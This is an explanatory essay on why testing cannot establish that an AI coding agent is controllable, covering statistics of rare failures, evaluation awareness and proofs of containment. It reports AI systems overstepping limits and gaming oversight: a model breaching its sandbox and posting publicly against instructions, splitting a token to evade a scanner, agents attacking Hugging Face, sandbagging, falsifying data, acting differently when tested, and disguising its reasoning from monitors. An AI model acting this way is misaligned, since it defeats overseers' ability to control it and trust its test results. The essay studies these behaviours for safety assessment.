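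Repeating a test is worth much more when the failure is a matter of chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took one reply to each, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when they took 10,000 replies to each. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with one reply but reached only 64% with 10,000, so a single round of testing would have rated the two models equally safe. But even 10,000 repeats provide no evidence about requests left out of the test.

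### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one session. If sessions are independent and *p* never changes, the chance that *n* sessions in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

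*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is very close when *p* is small. The result is known as the rule of three, under which the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*. For the 20 staged attempts, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 15% (the exact figure is 14%).

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It is not the chance that this particular agent's rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on the prior.

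If the coding company runs 3,000 test sessions and all are clean, the upper limit on the rate of irreversible actions is 1 in 1,000 sessions. At that rate, the agent would do something irreversible about a thousand times a year. The company's claim requires a rate of at most 1 in a billion, which is a million times lower. To support it, the company would need about 3 billion clean sessions, or 3,000 years of normal use.

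Even very large tests can be unlikely to detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. It has about a 10% chance of appearing. If the assessors thought before the simulation that there was a 10% chance the model had such a flaw, a clean result would lower their estimate to only about 9.1%.

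### What software engineers already knew

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached this conclusion about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that testing can't show that complex software meets the aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They say the requirement isn't unreasonable, because a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

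Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

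They allow one exception, for a system that handles a single input a month and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second. It would need only 16 days of testing. The coding company is partly in this position, since it can run as many test sessions at once as it can pay for. But at $1 a session, 3 billion sessions would cost $3 billion, while a year's use of the agent might be worth $1 million.

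Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that this hasn't happened except to run the software for a long time without a failure. This is a problem for AI developers, because retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour may change many others. Clean results from before the retraining then count for much less.

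The company could avoid the long test by combining safeguards, but only if they fail independently. If it has three, and 3,000 clean trials of each show that each fails at most 1 time in 1,000, then independence would make the chance of all three failing together at most 1 in a billion, after 9,000 trials instead of 3 billion. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption in aircraft software, where separate teams write several versions of a program in the hope that they won't share mistakes. They concluded that no feasible experiment could establish independence at these levels. If all three of the company's safeguards rely on one login system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the true risk is at least 10,000 times the calculated one, and the 9,000 trials would probably not reveal this.

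In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want engineers to understand a system almost completely when requirements are this strict, with tests as supporting evidence. Nobody understands machine learning that well, so they prefer to put a machine-learning system behind simpler guards that engineers can understand, and to rely on the guards.

### Adding a prior without inventing one

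The rule of three leaves out what the assessors knew before the test. Bayes' rule can include that knowledge, but a full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend a prior that detailed. Researchers at City University in London developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the part of the prior she is willing to defend, then calculates the result for the least favourable complete prior consistent with it.

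The coding company's assessors could defend one statement, that there is a 90% chance that the agent is controllable and so never causes the disaster. They have no view on how often an uncontrollable agent would cause it. After *n* clean sessions, the chance of a disaster in the next 1,000,000 is at most the largest value, over every possible *p*, of:

0.1 × (1 − *p*)^*n* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000,000] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)^*n*]

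The top line is the chance that the agent is uncontrollable, passes the test and then fails during the year. The bottom line is the chance that it passes the test at all. The worst value of *p* is low enough to give the agent a fair chance of passing the test, but high enough to make a later failure a real risk.

| Clean sessions | Highest chance of disaster in the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
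| 3,000 | 9.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6% |
| 39,000,000 | 0.1% |

The 3,000 clean sessions that looked a million times too weak still add almost nothing here. But the company now needs about 39 million clean sessions to meet its limit instead of 3 billion. The comparison is loose, since the rule of three gives a limit on a rate and this method gives a chance of disaster. The number is lower because of the 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly zero. If the assessors could defend only 50%, the company would need about 280 million.

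No test of a feasible length could have produced that 90%. It has to come from some other argument, for example that the agent has no route to an outside server. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore helps show how much the safety claim depends on that other argument. It also gives a company a reason to spend money on such arguments once its tests are long and running them further adds little. But 39 million sessions is still 39 years of the company's normal use.

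### Extrapolating from near misses

So far each session has counted only as a pass or a fail. A session can also show how close the system came to failing, and researchers have tried to use this information to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in response. They measure it by sampling many replies or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. They then look at how fast the ten highest values in the test set rise as queries become rarer.

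Suppose that of 1,000 test queries, about 1 in 10 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, about 1 in 100 is above 1 in 10,000, and the worst is at 1 in 100. These probabilities are 10^−8, 10^−4 and 10^−2, so the exponent halves each time queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour 10% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about a third of the time. The developer therefore has a warning even though the model may never have misbehaved in the test.

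Jones and colleagues derive this pattern from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high to build flood walls. They convert each elicitation probability *P* into a score, −log(−log *P*), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

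Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a standard bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, which is close to what the coding company wants to know. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and they warn that it might act differently in open-ended work.

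The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues extended them by a factor of at most 1,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen if real use includes a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set, because the fitted line then describes only the ordinary inputs. It can also happen if the trend stops following a straight line beyond the tested range.

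Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that its scores on common inputs predict its scores on rare ones. In two simple settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with traps, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is appealing, but someone would have to check that it works for kinds of input that were missing from the training.

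Other researchers make rare failures more common, then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version of it. They count how often this version gives harmful answers, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no access to the model's internals. They approach the rare event in stages. For example, they find the worst tenth of prompts, then the worst tenth of prompts similar to those, and multiply the fractions. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce extremely long answers. But their prompts come from an artificial random process, and they say the results don't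 estimate how often this happens in real use.

For the coding company, extrapolating from 3,000 test sessions to a year's 1,000,000 means a factor of about 330, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. But the company would need a score for how close each session came to an escape. It is easy to calculate how probable a model makes one sentence about chlorine gas, but hard to see how anyone would do the same for an escape, which might take hundreds of actions in an order that nobody has written down. A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten also gives little assurance when the risk is near the limit, since a true risk of 1 in 500 could be forecast as 1 in 5,000.

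### When the test is shorter than the job

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff noticed the failures after they had started using the model under monitoring.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up when they were blocked. This model spent an hour looking for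 a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its results.

Suppose the company had tested the model in half-hour sessions, and this weakness took at least an hour to find. Every session would have been clean, whether the company ran 3,000 or 3 billion of them. The rule of three would have given a tiny upper limit even though the detection probability was zero. The rule assumes that test sessions are like real ones, and a half-hour test isn't like a real session in which the model keeps trying for an hour.

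Even when no such threshold exists, long sessions reduce the value of short tests. If the coding company's 3,000 clean sessions lasted 20 minutes each, they total 1,000 hours, equivalent to 50 sessions of 20 hours. For 50 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% per session. This assumes the danger per hour is constant, but it may well rise as the agent learns what doesn't work.

In a second case of such learning, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected a login token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. The second attempt depended on the result of the first, so the two were not independent trials. OpenAI adds that each step in such a sequence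 can look acceptable, so a test of single actions could pass all of them.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Staff had been using the model again for several weeks and had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

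This is decent evidence that the old failures are now less likely. It's weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI built the tests from failures it already knew about. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it also wants limited, monitored use, with the ability to pause. That is sensible as long as people can stop the first serious failure. The coding company can't assume this, because it is still trying to establish whether they can.

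Making tests more like real use helps. Williams and colleagues compared 60 of their predictions with what models later did in real conversations, and most were within a factor of two to five. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. Changes in what users asked for mattered less.

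Agents that use tools are harder to test realistically, because giving an untried agent access to live systems may cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of past responses. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it was wrong almost half the time, little better than guessing. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, so even realistic tasks can mislead.

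### Failures that need more than one agent

A test of one agent cannot expose a failure that requires two agents. Suppose one coding session leaves a password in a shared file to help whoever works there next. Another session, stuck on its own task, finds the password and uses it to access a server it shouldn't, though neither session would have caused trouble alone.

Safety engineers are familiar with this problem. Rueß and Burton call a system complex when its parts interact in ways that nobody could predict from studying the parts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, many of the worst recent failures involved components that were each working as specified. Their examples include Chernobyl and the 2008 banking collapse, though in some of their examples a faulty component set off the wider failure.

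The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If each pair had a one in a million chance per day of combining in a dangerous way, the chance of at least one dangerous combination on a given day would be about 1 in 22,000 for ten agents and about 39% for 1,000. A company that tested ten agents for a month and then deployed a thousand could be badly surprised, even though no individual agent had changed. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents.

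Agents can affect one another without a direct connection. OpenAI closed its model's contest entry quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and used the method. One was Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic and entered by another firm, which found the entry, built on it and credited it. This did no harm, but one company's agent had passed a discovery to another's through an ordinary public website. The coding company could isolate its sessions from one another and still miss a route like this.

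The company can at least test agents in groups, but 50 agents working together for a day without a disaster count as one clean trial of the group, however many sessions they complete. A clean year gives 365 trials and, by the rule of three, an upper limit of about 0.8% on the daily chance of a disaster. If the true rate were that high, the company should expect about three disasters in the following year.

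## Testing a system that may behave differently when tested

In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University measured the emissions of two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads. The cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen later admitted that its software detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the problem, because the cars would have passed each time.

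Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, since much of its training consists of graded tasks. This makes controllability unusually hard to test. A bridge doesn't respond differently to a load because an inspector put it there, but a coding agent might, and its assessors don't know whether it would. An agent inclined to work against its overseers may also be inclined to hide this from them, so a test could be least reliable for the agents that assessors most need to catch.

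Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Its effect on a clean result depends on how often the agent recognises a test and on what it does then. Let *d* be the detection probability when the agent suspects nothing, *r* the share of tests it recognises, and *h* the chance that recognition makes an uncontrollable agent pass a test it would otherwise have failed. Then:

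effective detection probability = *d* × (1 − *r* × *h*)

Suppose the company's test has a nominal 90% chance of detecting an uncontrollable agent, but such an agent would recognise 80% of tests and always behave well in those. The effective chance of detection is then 90% × 20%, or 18%. A clean result lowers the probability that the agent is uncontrollable from 10% to about 8.35%, rather than to the 1.1% the assessors had expected.

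More tests help if the agent fails to recognise some of them. But if 80% of uncontrollable agents recognise every test and hide their faults, no number of clean results can bring the estimated probability that the agent is uncontrollable below about 8.2%. The company needs a detection probability of 99.1% to meet its limit with a single test. Even a test that always exposed an unsuspecting agent would fall short if the agent recognised more than 0.9% of tests and hid its faults in them.

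### How often models notice, and what changes when they do

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants at an imaginary AI company. They found no sabotage, but when asked, the models could reliably tell the tests from records of ordinary use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

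Models also recognize possible tests without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests on the model the company released that September, includes results from Apollo Research. Apollo read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It mentioned that Astra might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. When Astra was allowed the most reasoning, the figure was 50.6%.

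These percentages measure *r* only roughly, since a model may notice a test and not mention it. To measure *h*, researchers have to change what the model believes. Apollo and OpenAI did this in a September 2025 study, described in The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. They had trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is probably the result that Feakins and colleagues thought might leave an acceptable risk.

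However, the training also made the models more explicit about the fact that they might be being tested. When the researchers removed such remarks from the chain of thought, covert actions became more common, and adding them made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the models' belief that they were being tested. Editing a model's reasoning may disturb it in other ways, but the two edits had opposite effects, as one would expect if the belief mattered.

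A cruder method is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the coding agent reacted like Fable 5.2, recognising a test would suppress about four-fifths of its failures. With *r* still at 80%, the effective detection probability would be about 33%, and the estimate after a clean result would be about 7%.

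Models can also behave worse when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in a test far more often (57.0% to 83.7% of cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use). Models that correctly guessed what the test was for respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

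The match between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a model always looks safer than it is when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank models even though it misjudged how often they would misbehave.

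### Underperforming on purpose

A model may behave better in tests than in use, which would undermine an argument in a safety case that the model is trustworthy. It may also deliberately do worse in tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would undermine a different argument, that the model is unable to cause harm.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The instructions in such tests strongly influence how deceptive the model is, so this is better evidence that GPT-5 could sandbag than that it would in ordinary work. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks a model might sandbag in order to be deployed or to be monitored less closely. A model might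 also do badly in a test because the task requires dishonesty and the model is reluctant to be dishonest.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests several ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. A developer could show that the model lacks the ability to sandbag, or that a reliable monitor would have noticed the intention. Failing that, the developer could train the model on examples of excellent performance at tasks very similar to the test. The theory is that a model can't easily keep sandbagging after such training, so if it still fails, it probably can't do the task.

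This last argument assumes that the model can't resist the training, that the examples come from somebody at least as capable as the model really is, and that they suit the way the model works. If a model is good at solving physics problems by running simulations, and the examples all use algebra, the training may leave it looking weaker than it is. The argument is also harder to make for the coding agent, because its tasks take many steps, and after a few of them it may be in a situation that none of the examples covered.

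### Training away the symptom

A developer who finds bad behaviour in a test will usually train the model until the behaviour stops. This can fix the cause or remove only the symptom. In the 2025 study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging an imaginary future model. Training against covert actions suppressed the sabotage, but hostile prompts brought it back. Ordinary tests after the training would have suggested that the problem was gone.

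It is harder to establish whether this has happened by accident. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a second target nearby that they were not supposed to touch. The older GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked that target 55.4% of the time at its highest setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it built no training tasks to target this test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. It also built two related tests only after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have trained on them. These are good precautions, but Astra may still have learned more generally to behave well around anything that looks like a test. OpenAI also warns that zero attacks here don't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

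### An assessor that would not count its own clean results

In January 2026 Apollo received two early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo didn't treat the result as evidence for or against alignment, because it didn't believe it could learn much about whether the model was aligned "without substantial further experiments".

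Apollo thought that *r* in the formula was high and didn't know *h*, so it couldn't say how much evidence the result provided. Apollo was right to conclude this rather than report a clean result with a caveat, because readers tend to remember the result and forget the caveat.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the previous version did. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. This drop is therefore ambiguous, because a model may have stopped noticing tests or just stopped writing about them.

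Anthropic still had to decide how dangerous Opus 4.6 was. One of the main claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* is that the model couldn't undermine the assessment of its own alignment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, METR considered several subclaims weak without more analysis, and would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model. So the test evidence needed support from evidence that became available only after release.

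Apollo took the same position on Astra eight months later. It had three days for testing, with access to the chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In another 20,000 runs, where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the falsification rate in those runs at 0.015%, but even that many runs can't show how Astra would have behaved if it had thought the task was real. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

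### Why noticing a test need not mean deception

A sceptic would say that this concern is exaggerated because noticing a test is ordinary. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and nobody concludes from this that they are plotting. Many tests also contain clues so obvious that an intelligent model would almost certainly notice them. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes a similar argument from researchers who study metagaming, meaning a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it. They think metagaming is useful in many situations and harmless in itself. They looked for a misaligned persona in a model whose metagaming had increased during training, and found none.

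A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the results misleading even if the model isn't deceptive, just as an exam overstates what an honest student knows if she revised only for the exam. The study by Hsu and Arnesen suggests that much of the difference between test and use comes from models guessing wrongly about what the tester wants. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

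An agent could also escape its overseers' control while sincerely but wrongly believing that it is in an exercise. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident, and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went beyond their permitted task.

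Assessors might be able to tell a deceptive model from one that is merely treating the test as an exam by looking at the direction of its errors. A model that is hiding something should consistently err towards whatever result it thinks will keep it in use, while one that has misunderstood the test will sometimes look worse than it is. Assessors could also vary the consequences, telling the model in some runs that a bad result will lead to retraining and in others that nobody will act on the result. A model protecting a goal has more reason to change its behaviour when it expects retraining. They could also check whether the model tells the tester that it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's written principles for Claude, under which the model may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences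 could be real.

None of these checks is conclusive, because a capable deceiver might anticipate them. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* discusses models that seek reward for its own sake and models that seek it to achieve something else later. The second kind is much more worrying, but both do whatever they think the grader wants. According to the post, researchers can't currently tell them apart in a real model. The coding agent's assessors should therefore respond to its awareness of being tested by lowering the test's detection probability, which they can justify without knowing the agent's motives. They shouldn't treat the awareness as a sign of guilt and raise their 10%.

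### More realistic tests

If the agent can't recognise a test, *r* is zero and the problem disappears, so developers have built tests from real work. OpenAI ran the kind of simulation that Williams and colleagues had described on both Astra and Sol, using 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding sessions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra still received fewer flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test.

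Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of these tasks, though, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The last comparison isn't exact, because the original sessions came from a mixture of models. Leaving out the suspicious cases also assumes that a model mentions its suspicions, which Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 gives reason to doubt. If an uncontrollable coding agent would recognise 9.6% of tests and hide its faults in those, an agent that passed an otherwise perfect test would still have about a 1.1% chance of being uncontrollable, around ten times the level the company needs.

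Tests also have to become more realistic as models improve. OpenAI says that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify, because better models detect small inconsistencies in what their tools return. Developers who rely on realism are assuming that they can remove clues faster than new models get better at detecting them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

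An assessor who can read a model's reasoning may not need to disguise the test, since a plan to behave well only until the test ends would appear in that reasoning. This works only if the model has to write its plans down and does so legibly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* separates visible scheming, which a reader of the model's output would easily spot, from obfuscated scheming, which the output disguises, and hidden scheming, which never appears in the output. According to the paper, monitoring can work against visible scheming, but it would be much harder to rely on against obfuscated scheming and impossible to rely on against hidden scheming with the methods of the time.

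In its summary *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research expected near-term safety cases to rest on three supports: a monitor that works even against a model trying to evade it, evidence that the model can't scheme illegibly, and evidence that it couldn't do much harm by scheming. OpenAI's Astra has weakened all three. It is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability, so the third is hard to claim without further safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

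One measure is how well a model can control the form of its reasoning, for example by writing it only in lower-case letters when told to. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam reports a study led by OpenAI in which 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. When OpenAI later compared passages of reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra also tends to write less reasoning, often leaving out what a monitor would need, and can do far more than earlier models without writing any. When told to sandbag, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

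There are several reasons not to overstate this. Astra was told to evade in the tests of evasion, and in most other tests it respected restrictions more often than Sol did. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. A specialised monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt at sabotage. To support subclaim 2, that the monitor flags attempts to get round the controls, the coding company therefore needs a monitor that watches what the agent does. But sandbagging in a test may involve only a wrong answer and no suspicious action, and in such cases Astra's reasoning was the best evidence available.

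OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has become so much better at controlling its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the reasoning during training. Such grading might have taught the model to write what graders like to read. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

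### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it thinks it is being tested. In principle, this can detect awareness that the model never puts in writing. Anthropic used such tools on audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

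cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because 43% is closer to a combination of *r* and *h* than most published figures, and yet it can't go into the formula. The missing experiment would suppress the internal signal for "this is a test", run the same tasks again and count the difference. That would assume the researchers had found the whole signal, and that suppressing it changed nothing else. A model made less suspicious might also become less careful in general, and then some of the extra failures would be the experimenters' doing. When Apollo summarised the research in 2024, it knew of no technique for reading a model's internals that was robust enough to support a safety case.

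### Evidence from real use

The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Developers can likewise monitor a model during real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. OpenAI found a failure this way that a test designer might not have thought of. An employee told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to cover security notifications too and switched them off.

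If a month of monitored real use had a 50% chance of exposing an uncontrollable coding agent, a month without incident would lower the 8.35% to about 4.4%. This assumes that the monitors would notice the failure, that people could stop it before it did irreversible damage, and that the agent isn't waiting for a better opportunity. The last assumption is the most troublesome. An agent that understands its situation might behave well for as long as its access is limited, so the limits that make the trial safer may also reduce what the company learns about how the agent would behave with wider access.

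### Four claims for Apollo to check

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months. thezvi reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks by red teams do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
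- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This is a better plan than another round of tests. Apollo will see training data, intermediate versions of models, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, so it can also look for the causes of that behaviour. But if the fourth claim is false, finding no attempts during internal use shows mainly that nobody detected any, and a clean result from the red team is weaker evidence too. Apollo would do well to settle the fourth claim first, and Astra's results suggest it is the hardest to support.

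The terms also limit what outsiders will learn. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September, because the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said these conditions would make it easy for the company to hide things.

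## Asking whether a proof could settle the matter

An agent can fool testers by behaving well only in tests. But if the coding company's engineers could prove that no session can reach an outside server, that would hold whatever the agent wanted or suspected. Some researchers hope to equip AI systems with proofs of this kind. Others think they can prove that nobody can fully control a sufficiently advanced AI. Either proof could be stronger evidence than any number of clean sessions, if it really applied to the agent.

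### Why no checker is right about every program

Most of the impossibility arguments go back to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis. It concerns properties of what programs do when they run, such as whether they delete files. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

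Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

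If someone takes any harmless program and adds a final line that deletes the company's backups, the new program deletes them only if the original finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program deletes backups could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other kinds of behaviour.

For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the backups if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Anyone who could say for certain whether this program will ever delete the backups would have settled whether such a number exists.

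### The containment result

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far cleverer than any human. They say containing it would require an algorithm that predicts whether running a program on a given input will harm humans, and blocks the program if so. They replace the line about backups in the last example with an instruction that harms humans. The prediction is then undecidable, so no algorithm can do this perfectly.

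This result is about all programs, but a superintelligence would be only one program. Alfonseca and colleagues address this by assuming that a superintelligence could run any other program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Predicting what it would do with every input would then mean predicting what every program would do.

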